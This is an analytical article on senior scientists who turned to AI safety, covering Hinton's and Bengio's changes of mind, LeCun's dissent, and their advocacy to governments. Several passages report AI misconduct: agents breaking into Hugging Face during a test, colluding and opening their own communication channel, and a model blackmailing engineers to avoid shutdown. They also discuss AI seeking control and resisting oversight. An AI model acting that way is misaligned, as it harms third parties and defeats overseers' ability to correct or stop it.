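# Senior scientists who turned to AI safety late in their careers

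## Who moved to AI safety late in a career, and from what

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Since about 2013, several scientists with established reputations in other work have moved into it late in their careers. They can be called senior entrants. The best known are the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, and two pioneers of modern machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their arrival drew far more notice than a doctoral student's would have. It is harder to say whether it also changed what happened in laboratories and governments, because AI itself was changing so fast at the time.

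### What the worry is about

The worry starts with how developers build these systems. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, a learning algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights to reduce it slightly. Training the largest models takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, the patterns a network comes to rely on emerge from training, and no engineer writes them in. For example, a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 learns by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text, and nobody programs in the rules of grammar.

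In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a reward or a penalty, and is adjusted by the algorithm toward whatever earned more. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) describes a Google DeepMind network that received only the screen of an Atari video game and the goal of raising the score. It had no built-in knowledge of aliens, bullets, left or right, but within hours it played better than people. Developers now use the same method on language models after the first round of training, with rewards that come from human ratings or from checks on whether mathematics or code is correct.

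An agent, in the sense relevant to safety, is an AI system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the broader textbook definition, "an entity that perceives and acts", which includes thermostats. The agents that worry people today are mostly language models with tools, such as a web browser, a memory or control of a computer, that let them plan and carry out many steps with little human oversight.

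AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. This is difficult because a score is only a stand-in for what people want. In the Quanta interview, Russell gave the example of a domestic robot that has to feed hungry children, finds the fridge empty and puts the cat in the oven. The robot does well by its objective, but the objective leaves out something so obvious that nobody thought to include it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell argues on the same grounds that a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely are enough for a catastrophe, even if the machine has no consciousness or malice.

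Loss of control is when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The abilities that could lead to it, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the Safety Report, are evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. When the report came out in February 2026, its contributors saw perhaps early signs of these behaviours in existing systems, but no great skill at them. That assessment already looks dated, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. An essay listed on Yoshua Bengio's website treats the incident as a turning point for AI safety.

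### The field before they came

Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. Russell quotes the lecture in *If We Succeed* and remarks that researchers seldom took up the question in the AI literature because they focused on achieving success rather than on its consequences.

Most of those who took up AI safety in the 2000s worked outside university computer science. The most prominent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who ran a small nonprofit and wrote for an online following. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had a post at Oxford. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized a thought experiment he had published in 2003, in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the planet into them. Neither man had the kind of record in machine learning that would have made researchers in the field pay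 attention.

In *OpenAI!*, a blog post of June 2022, Aaronson describes how AI safety looked from a neighbouring discipline. He had known of Yudkowsky's circle since about 2005 but had kept his distance, partly because he doubted that dangerous machines were coming soon. He also thought that, even if the danger was real, so little was known about a future superintelligence that anything done about it today would probably be useless or make matters worse.

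In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls why he and most of his machine learning colleagues saw AI safety as a distant concern. They believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work quite differently from current methods, so nobody could design safety mechanisms for it yet. They also expected society to gain large benefits long before any danger appeared. Bengio thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, but he carried on with his own research. Others in the mainstream AI community simply dismissed the concerns, as Krakovna (2015) mentions in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*.

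For years the usual estimate was only about 100 full-time AI safety researchers worldwide, a figure accurate to no better than an order of magnitude. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, estimated that about 300 people worked in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. A follow-up, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, puts the figures at about 600 and 500. These are one person's tallies of organisations and their staff, and the newer model assumes that each organisation always had its present headcount, so it overestimates earlier years. Comparing the totals in the two posts is a safer way to measure growth. By that comparison, the number of people in technical work doubled in three years and the number in non-technical work grew fivefold.

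In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for grants funded by the entrepreneur Elon Musk. McAleese later counted about the same number of individual full-time technical researchers. Most of the applicants evidently did not become AI safety specialists, either because they got no money or because their interest ended with the funding. In 2015 academics were already willing to work on the subject, at least part-time and with someone else's money, but it was not yet a field.

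### The five moves

| Scientist | Earlier field | Main honours | Age and year | Form of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Rational decision-making and machine learning; co-author of the standard AI textbook | IJCAI Computers and Thought Award; Blaise Pascal Chair | About 51, 2013 | Stayed a professor at Berkeley, changed topic, founded a research centre there in 2016 |
| Max Tegmark | Cosmology and quantum information | Hubble Fellowship; professorship at MIT | Mid-forties, 2014 | Stayed at MIT, co-founded a nonprofit, then turned his own research toward AI |
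| Scott Aaronson | Quantum computing and computational complexity | Alan T. Waterman Award; PECASE, a US presidential award for young scientists | 41, 2022 | Took leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work at OpenAI, then built an alignment group in Austin |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks | Turing Award for 2018, shared; Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, after the move | 75, 2023 | Left Google in order to speak publicly |
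| Yoshua Bengio | Neural networks | Turing Award for 2018, shared | 59, 2023 | Kept his chair in Montreal, changed his research, later co-founded the nonprofit LawZero |

Most rows in the table simplify by giving a single year. Russell put a section headed "What if we do succeed?" in the first edition of his textbook in 1994, almost twenty years before the date in the table. The later date is when, according to Time, the question began to preoccupy him. That same year, an email from Human Rights Watch drew him into campaigning against autonomous weapons. Tegmark's research changed more slowly than his public activity. According to his MIT faculty profile, *Max Tegmark*, he worked mainly on cosmology and quantum information for his first 25 years as a physicist, and he is still involved in one cosmology collaboration.

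Aaronson barely fits the description "late in a career". When a reader of his blog asked whether he was too old to contribute to AI, he answered that he was "only" 41 and would anyway be doing the same kind of theory as before on a new subject. He kept 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre and expected to return to it full-time within a year. He stayed at OpenAI for two years, according to the World Science Festival's *Scott Aaronson*. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he announced a grant for students and postdocs in Austin to continue the work. He was also less of an outsider than he appears in the table, since he began his doctorate in AI before switching to quantum computing.

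Only Hinton gave up a post for good. He had worked part-time at Google for a decade, CNN reported, and he said he was leaving to speak freely about the risks of AI and had no wish to criticise the company. The others kept their university chairs and changed what they worked on, which tenure allows, and they could have changed back. Hinton, at 75, warned about AI but proposed no new research programme, whereas Russell and Bengio each came to propose a different way of building AI.

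Hinton and Bengio spent their careers working on the AI techniques that now alarm them, and Russell taught AI to a generation of students. Tegmark came from physics and Aaronson from theoretical computer science, and both hoped the tools of their fields would transfer to AI safety.

Less famous scientists also moved to AI safety. Steve Omohundro, who trained as a physicist and then worked on machine learning, argued in a 2008 paper that almost any sufficiently capable goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself and acquire resources. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others in 2014 and went on to lead it.

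The cases differ most in timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made language models widely known, in November 2022. Russell and Tegmark had moved most of a decade earlier, when the case for concern rested mostly on argument. Aaronson moved five months before the release, already impressed by GPT-3. Hinton and Bengio moved in the months after it, having concluded that machines were much closer to human ability than they had believed.

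### Telling a person's effect from the effect of the times

McAleese's figures for the number of people in AI safety rise from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Hinton and Bengio spoke up during that period, but it is hard to say how many of the 700 newcomers they drew in. A headcount can't isolate their influence, because AI capabilities, public alarm and the number of eminent scientists who were worried all rose together. The chatbots alone might have frightened as many people into the field if both men had kept quiet.

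The field also influenced the scientists. Aaronson says he waited until he could point to GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 to justify the topic to critics. He adds that the best time to take up a fringe subject may be when one can foresee how it will become mainstream. He also credits the groundwork of Paul Christiano, his former undergraduate student, who had left quantum computing for AI safety years before. If eminent people join a field when it is about to become respectable, their arrival will precede its growth whether or not they cause any of it.

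In a New York Times interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton said he consoled himself about his part in building AI with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Many laboratories were working on neural networks, and another group will usually find a technique that one misses. The excuse seems weaker for his warning, because very few people could leave Google as a founder of the technology and say that it frightened them. It applies better to technical proposals. Whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on who proved it, and a less famous researcher might have published the same idea a year later, so the senior scientist's contribution may only be to have published it sooner.

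The best first-hand account comes from Bengio, and it suggests that a careful argument from an eminent, respected colleague may not be enough to change a scientist's direction. Bengio read Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) in preprint. He followed the arguments and became more aware of the risk, but still believed that AI research was on a good course. About four years later, ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind within months. This is one man's recollection, though, and the book may still have contributed. Bengio already knew the arguments when he saw the new systems, and without them he might have interpreted the evidence differently, or later.

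Russell and Tegmark acted before the boom, so their influence is easier to isolate than that of scientists who moved later, but it is still hard to separate from other causes. The 2015 open letter came within months of Bostrom's book, amid rapid advances in neural networks and public warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Musk, and Musk's grant money followed soon after. Crediting the letter with the research that came afterwards requires estimating how much of that research Musk's money would have funded without the letter.

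A persuasive claim of influence therefore needs more specific evidence than a rising curve. For a technical idea, the evidence would be that other researchers use the method and trace it to the senior scientist, and that nobody else had already published an equivalent. For a law or an institution, it would be a record of who proposed it, who paid for it and whom the decision-makers consulted, preferably written before anyone had a reason to share out the credit. Even then, the person may only have made something happen a year or two sooner, though that could still matter a good deal in a field where capabilities change this quickly.

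## Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton spent much of his career trying to make neural networks more like the brain because he assumed the brain was better at learning. In early 2023 he came to suspect that neural networks were better. Yoshua Bengio changed his mind in the same months for a different reason. He had believed that language models lacked deliberate reasoning. Then he saw that GPT-4 was better at it than earlier models, even though, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had only scaled up the same design.

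### What Hinton saw

Hinton had used artificial networks to study the brain, because whatever made a model learn better might be a clue to how the brain learns. He also assumed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter, as he recalls in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*. According to Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, Hinton had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but in March 2023 he told CBS that it might take 20 years or less.

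Two days after news broke that he was leaving Google, Hinton explained himself at a technology conference, EmTech Digital. According to Coconote's machine transcript, *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, he had given GPT-4 a puzzle in which some rooms in his house are white, some blue and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. He asked what he should do if he wanted all the rooms to be white in two years. GPT-4 recommended painting the blue rooms yellow. Hinton hadn't expected it to manage that, though he estimated its reasoning at an IQ of only 80 or 90.

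One puzzle is slight evidence, and a comparison between two kinds of hardware seems to have influenced Hinton more. The same weights can run on any digital computer. Analog hardware could use much less power by exploiting the quirks of a particular chip, but the weights it learned would work only on that chip and the knowledge would be lost if the chip failed. Brains have the same problem, so a student has to learn by imitating what the teacher says and does. Hinton calls this process slow and painful in the abstract of his May 2023 Cambridge lecture (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023).

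### Do digital networks learn better than brains?

Hinton's first argument was that chatbots store far more knowledge per connection than the brain does. The largest chatbots of 2023 had about a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion, yet he estimated that a chatbot held a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. On those figures, it stored 100,000 times as much per connection. Hinton credited backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards from an error in the output to find how the strength of each connection should change. He thinks the brain probably uses a different, and perhaps much worse, method.

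The thousand is a guess, and OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size when it released the model. The comparison also leaves out how much each learner has seen. A person of 70 has lived about 2.2 billion seconds, so the brain has about 45,000 connections for every second of experience. A language model has relatively few connections for the vast amount of text it learns from, so it has to store its knowledge more compactly. Hinton's figures suggest that backpropagation is very good at this kind of compression, but not that it learns more than a brain does from the same experience. Children probably still do better by that measure, since they learn to speak from a tiny fraction as much language.

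The argument from sharing is stronger. Hinton asked his audience to imagine 10,000 copies of one model, each processing different data. Each copy computes how its weights should change, and then every copy applies the average of those changes.

A model with two weights can show how this works. The first weight is its answer to question A, for which the correct answer is 4, and the second is its answer to question B, for which the correct answer is 2. Both weights start at zero. Copy 1 is trained only on question A and copy 2 only on question B. In each round, each copy calculates a change equal to half its error.

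| | Answer to A (truth: 4) | Answer to B (truth: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start, both copies | 0 | 0 |
| Change worked out by copy 1 | +2 | 0 |
| Change worked out by copy 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Both copies after averaging once | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both copies after ten rounds | 3.77 | 1.89 |
| Copy 1 after ten rounds without sharing | 4.00 | 0 |

After one round, copy 2 has improved on a question it was never given. After ten rounds, both copies are nearly right about both questions. On its own, copy 1 would have mastered A and learned nothing about B.

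Hinton overstated the benefit when he told the conference that whenever one copy learns something, all the others know it. In the example, averaging halves the effect of each lesson on the weights, and with 10,000 copies, something only one of them had seen would have a ten-thousandth of its effect. Conflicting data produce a compromise, so if copy 2 had learned that the answer to A was 0, both copies would settle on 2. The averaged result is also the same as a single computer would get by processing both examples before adjusting its weights. Copying therefore saves time but doesn't extract more from each example.

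Ten thousand copies of a model that share what they learn can get through in a day what one copy would need 27 years to read. Hinton compared a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million. If a disease affects one person in a thousand, the first doctor has probably seen it about once and the second about 100,000 times. People can't pool experience on anything like this scale, because speech carries only about 39 bits a second, a figure Bengio quotes in his August 2023 essay. At that rate, passing on a single bit for each of a trillion connections in a neural network would take about 800 years of uninterrupted talking.

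The advantage lasts only as long as the copies have new data to learn from. When an audience member asked whether the text would run out, Hinton answered that video would supply plenty more. The advantage also applies mainly during training. The copies of a chatbot that answer the public generally run with fixed weights, so they don't learn from each other's conversations. They can still send each other messages, which is closer to how people share knowledge than to Hinton's averaging, but much faster. *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an example in a 2026 lecture in Toronto. He described how OpenAI's agents had exchanged information and set up their own place to communicate during the Hugging Face break-in.

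### From better learning to danger

The Cambridge abstract concludes that digital computation may soon be much more intelligent than people, but it does not mention any danger. At EmTech the moderator, Will Douglas Heaven, noticed the gap between intelligence and danger and said that the machines still seemed to need some motivation of their own. Hinton called this a very good point. Evolution gave people drives that they can hardly switch off, such as hunger and pain, and digital systems have none of these drives.

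Hinton answered that developers would let AI systems set their own subgoals, the intermediate aims on the way to a goal. More control over the world helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would soon learn that control is useful. Steve Omohundro had made essentially this argument in 2008, but Hinton had only recently come to believe that machines might soon be intelligent enough for it to matter.

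He also needed to show that such a system could get control and that people couldn't prevent it, and for this he relied on analogies. A machine much smarter than people could manipulate them as easily as a parent manipulates a two-year-old by asking whether he wants peas or cauliflower, when the child doesn't realize he could refuse both. Rules for the machine would work about as well as rules a two-year-old makes for his father. These analogies assume a very large gap in intelligence, so they are weak evidence about a system only somewhat smarter than its operators, especially if the operators have other AI systems to help them.

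In November 2023, Hinton (2023) argued in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people probably couldn't stop it, so the most urgent research question was how to make sure that it never wanted to. He also saw an advantage in machines that hadn't evolved, because they should be less prone to religion and war. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he was still making the argument from subgoals in September 2026. That argument has gained some experimental support since he first made it. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) recounts that in some of Anthropic's test scenarios, its model Claude tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Staying switched on is the sort of subgoal that Hinton had in mind, although artificial tests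 don't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

Hinton told the conference that he wished he had "a nice simple solution" to push. He has since become more hopeful about designing AI that cares about people, according to a profile on CEOInterviews. But 24 часа reports that he had thought the danger was about a decade off, and began to consider that it might come much sooner after seeing Christiano's forecasts.

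### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio knew in detail what language models couldn't do. He had worked for nearly a decade on bringing slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call "system 2", into neural networks. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, and he found enough incoherent answers to conclude that system 2 was still a long way off. Within a month or two, ChatGPT's command of language had begun to impress him anyway, and in March 2023 GPT-4 showed clear progress in reasoning.

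This undermined his old estimate for two reasons. GPT-4 probably worked on the same principles as earlier models, with more computing power and more or better data, so perhaps reasoning didn't require the ingredients he had called missing in his own papers. If it did require them, a method he had been working on for over two years might supply them. He shortened his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

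Bengio gave more weight than Hinton to what people might do with the technology. A little extra training, at almost no cost, could turn a harmless model into a malicious one. A program called AutoGPT had shown that people could cheaply turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. Bengio then read more of the AI safety literature and concluded that nobody knew how to make such an agent controllable. He signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton's Cambridge lecture in May gave Bengio another reason for concern, which was that once machines worked on the principles of human intelligence, the advantages of digital hardware would make them more intelligent than humans.

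In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio explains that he set out the arguments partly because he still wanted to be convinced that there was no need to worry.

Three years later, Bengio judged his earlier self more harshly. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to laboratory staff, he says he minimized his colleagues' arguments because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved.

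Motivated reasoning may well have influenced Bengio, but it isn't needed to explain why he used to doubt that dangerous machines were coming soon. Scott Aaronson had doubted it too, and he had no career in neural networks to protect. For most of Bengio's career, the systems in his laboratory really were incompetent. Motivated reasoning better explains why reading Russell's arguments in 2019 changed nothing in his work, since he says he understood them at the time.

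Bengio's change of mind also sounds more sudden in later retellings. In August 2023 he wrote that his concern "gradually grew" through the winter and spring. In the October 2026 letter, the dissonance becomes too much when ChatGPT comes out, and he feels at that moment that he has no choice. A TIME profile includes both versions, with a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT followed by months of adjustment. The 2023 account is probably the better guide to the sequence, because he wrote it within months of the events.

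His mood changed again once he had a research project of his own. In January 2026 he told Goldman that three years earlier he had been "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem, but that his optimism had since risen "by a big margin". He credited his work at LawZero on Scientist AI, a proposed system that estimates what is true and is not trained to pursue outcomes. He said a line of thinking, rather than a single breakthrough, had made him very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals, though he admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risk share this view.

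Bengio's own theory is a reason to be suspicious of this optimism. If researchers tend to believe whatever lets them carry on with work they love, then Bengio, who runs a laboratory for safe AI, has a motive to believe that safe AI is possible. His optimism is also limited. He thinks that a technical solution exists and can be ready in a reasonable number of years, but in October 2026 he was still warning that companies were racing ahead without one.

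### Why LeCun disagrees

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and saw the same systems in 2023. He called fears of extinction "preposterous", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in October 2026 he still had "zero concerns" about that summer's incidents with rogue agents and wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

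One of Yann LeCun's reasons is that present systems are not good enough. A news item from NYU (2026), where he is a professor, summarizes an interview in which he argued that the industry risks a dead end by concentrating on language models. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul that AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, and that it improves gradually in one field after another, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear. He made an exception for mathematics and software development, which is a large one because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so with software.

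This cannot be the main point of disagreement, because LeCun wants to build more capable systems himself through his company, AMI Labs. In Seoul he called for AI that understands its surroundings and lets robots do tasks they weren't trained to do. If he succeeds, the weaknesses of current systems will no longer be a reason not to worry.

He would then have to rely on his view that machines don't want power and that engineers can build in adequate safeguards. He regards dominance as a biological trait, not a product of intelligence, as the French site Developpez.com explains in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. The point about dominance doesn't refute Hinton's argument, because Hinton had already granted that machines lack evolved drives, and a system can seek control because it is useful for its task, without wishing to dominate anyone.

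Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun mainly about whether ordinary engineering can keep a system under control once it is more capable than the engineers. LeCun thinks it can, and in Seoul he claimed that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. The comparison works if AI fails as a machine does, through faults that testing can find, but much less well if the system searches for ways around its restrictions.

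The Hugging Face break-in doesn't settle the disagreement, because each side can explain it. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. Bengio writes of agents "colluding with each other against explicit instructions". Both descriptions could be partly right if the agents pursued the goal they had been given and ignored the limits that came with it. In that case LeCun's version is not very reassuring, since a system that breaks into another company to do what it was asked is the kind of system Hinton and Bengio fear. LeCun's position implies that competent containment should end such incidents even as the agents improve, and people can check whether it does.

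Bengio has moved somewhat closer to LeCun's position. Both now believe people can build powerful AI that stays under control, but they disagree about whether adding guardrails to today's agents would achieve this.

In 2023, Bengio offered a more general explanation for such disagreements, arguing that two people can agree on a probability and still disagree on what caution requires. When physicists debated in 1939 whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible, Enrico Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. This explanation fits many disputes about AI, but not those with someone who has no concerns at all, because he disagrees about whether there is a risk to handle.

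### What the reversals are worth as evidence

People seldom invent statements that damage themselves, so Hinton and Bengio deserve some extra trust when they call their own life's work dangerous. Hinton also told the EmTech audience that he would keep his investment in Cohere, a company that builds language models, so he was warning against something he stood to profit from. By late 2026 he was saying that humanity might have been better off never developing AI, in a Guardian interview reported in Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*. This is good evidence that both men are sincere, but they could still be wrong. Hinton also gave up less than it seems, because his age and his failing memory for technical work were among his stated reasons for retiring.

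Hinton and Bengio did not reach their conclusions independently. They are friends and long-time collaborators, they were reacting to the same models, and Bengio drew on Hinton's lecture. Hinton says a younger professor he thinks highly of urged him to speak out. But Bengio was not simply following Hinton. He signed the pause letter in March, before Hinton left Google, and his reasons came largely from his own research on reasoning.

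Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a leading researcher has a 60% chance of becoming alarmed if the danger is serious and a 30% chance if it isn't. One alarmed researcher then doubles the odds that the danger is serious, and two independent ones multiply them by four. LeCun's lack of alarm multiplies the odds by 0.57 (40% divided by 70%), so citing the two worried laureates without him overstates the evidence. Together, the three multiply the odds by about 2.3. If Bengio had only copied Hinton, the factor would be only 1.1.

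Psychological explanations add little, because each side has one for the other's view. Bengio attributes complacency to motivated reasoning, and LeCun attributes alarm at the laboratories to "paranoia" among followers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. Either could be right about some people's motives, but that wouldn't tell us whether anyone can control a superhuman agent.

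Hinton and Bengio are most credible on the question they spent their careers on, how well neural networks learn. Both knew the technology better than almost anyone, and progress still surprised them badly. That is a good reason to distrust confident claims that advanced AI is far away, and also a reason not to rely too heavily on their own new forecasts. Their expertise helps less on whether a capable system would seek control, where they relied largely on arguments that others had made years before. Bengio's estimate of 5 to 20 years, made in August 2023, covers 2028 to 2043, so it is too early to judge its accuracy.

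## Warning the public and advising governments

Hinton mostly warns the public about AI. Bengio does too, but he also chairs an assessment of the evidence to inform governments and runs his own research programme.

| | Warning the public | Assessing evidence for governments | Building a research programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A few hours per speech or interview | Many months for each edition | Years, usually full-time |
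| Current technical skill | Modest, as long as the principles haven't changed | Broad enough to judge new results in many subfields | Deep in at least one subfield |
| Independence | From an employer that the warning could hurt | From AI companies and from the governments that receive the advice | From funders who want a particular answer |
| Product | Attention, and sometimes pressure for a law | An account of the facts that opponents can share | Methods that others can test |
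| Typical failure | People hear the alarm but not what to do | The text comes out late and commits nobody to anything | The method fails, or developers don't use it |

A scientist who is an assessor, a campaigner and the head of a laboratory gives critics a reason to doubt their work in each role. An assessor has to be fair to colleagues who see no danger, but a campaigner wants to win and the head of a laboratory has a method to promote.

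### Hinton after Google

Hinton had spoken about the dangers of AI while he still worked for Google. In a 2021 speech to graduates in Mumbai, which CNN quoted when he resigned, he said that autonomous weapons frightened him much more than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off". By 2023 he no longer thought a takeover was so distant, and his job had become awkward because warnings about AI as a whole also applied to Google's products.

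The New York Times broke the news of Hinton's resignation from Google on 1 May 2023. Some readers thought he had left to attack the company, so he wrote on Twitter the same day that he had left to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted very responsibly. He offered the public his judgement of where the technology was heading, but he was not a whistleblower, because he produced no secret documents and accused nobody of wrongdoing. A company can't easily rebut a judgement like this, but a regulator can't investigate it either.

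In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for their work on neural networks in the 1980s. He used the prize to publicise his views on AI risk, although it had nothing to do with them. His short banquet speech that December covered the benefits of AI, then its misuse, and then the danger that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Politicians found the Nobel title useful. Sanders, in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, introduces him as "Nobel prize winner Dr Geoffrey Hinton". Newspapers perhaps needed it less, because they already called him the "godfather of AI" when he left Google, and headlines still used the nickname in September 2026.

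That month Senator Bernie Sanders brought Hinton to the Capitol. Stan (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that the plan for 16 September was a closed one-hour briefing by Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, with no speakers from the large AI companies. In September 2023, by contrast, technology executives had dominated a closed forum attended by more than 60 senators. The Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji, who attended, describes it in MIT Technology Review's *An inside look at Congress's first AI regulation forum* (2023) as an effort to rally senators rather than a real discussion of policy. She noticed that some senators simply repeated the executives' claims to the press.

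The 2026 briefing seems to have reached few people who needed persuading. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator in the room, according to Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing NBC News. The day before, Kennedy had tried on the Senate floor to rush through a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems, but another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked him with a single objection. The briefing therefore can't have inspired the bill, though Hinton's earlier warnings may have helped inspire it. Speakers on the Senate floor had cited his estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Hinton told CNN that week that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run.

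When asked how long Congress had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit (2026) reports that he said this during the briefing, while Ma and Fourlis report that he said it to reporters afterwards. The briefing was closed and has no public transcript, so outsiders can't check which account is right. For the same reason, his own word is the only evidence that the senators responded well to one of his arguments.

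That argument compared AI with medicines. A drug company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration that a product is safe before selling it, and Hinton wants independent evaluators to test AI models in a similar way. The comparison is easy for politicians to understand, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But unlike a drug in a laboratory, an AI model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a licence required only for sale would have come too late. Evaluators would have to work inside the companies and examine models that the public may never use.

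Hinton's message is not always easy to turn into a policy. After the briefing he told reporters, "We need to slow down." A week later he told the Atlantic that regulation should be a car's steering wheel and not its brakes. He may have meant that rules should guide development and that developers should also go more slowly, but a senator who wants only one of these can quote him in support. His estimate of the chance of extinction is also easy to misread, because a guess sounds more like a measurement when someone reads it out in the Senate. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* gives the estimate as 10 to 20% within three decades. Two days before Hinton met the senators, Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reported him saying that experts were guessing at the odds.

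### A proposal without a research programme

In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton suggested that developers try to build something like maternal instincts into AI. He said that people wouldn't be able to keep a much more intelligent machine submissive, and that the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Evolution gave mothers instincts that make a baby's crying hard to ignore. He argued that a system that really cared about people wouldn't want to lose that trait, just as most mothers wouldn't want to stop loving their children. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically.

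In 2023 he had used the example of a parent and a two-year-old to show how easily a superior intelligence could manipulate people, but now the same relationship gave him hope.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, called the idea the wrong framing at the same conference and argued for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred building cooperative relationships between people and AI. LeCun was friendlier than usual and described the idea as a simplified version of his own plan. He wants engineers to hardwire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails that include submission to humans and empathy.

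Li's objection is serious, because a good mother often overrules her child. Hinton conceded much of this in September 2026, when he told the Atlantic that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". A caring system might protect people from extinction and still leave them with no say. The more immediate problem is that nobody could start work on the proposal as it stood. Researchers would need a way to measure whether a system cares about people, a training method that produces that care, and some reason to think it would survive as the system became more capable. Hinton supplied none of these and didn't claim to.

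### Joint statements from 2023 to 2026

A joint statement can show that an eminent scientist isn't a lone eccentric. But everyone who signs has to accept the wording, and company leaders usually won't sign a demand that would cost their companies money.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, published the pause letter in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signers asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety protocols. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Russell, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who also signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

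In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't require signers to do anything, so executives of AI companies could sign it. Hinton and Bengio headed the list. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that the signers included hundreds of researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

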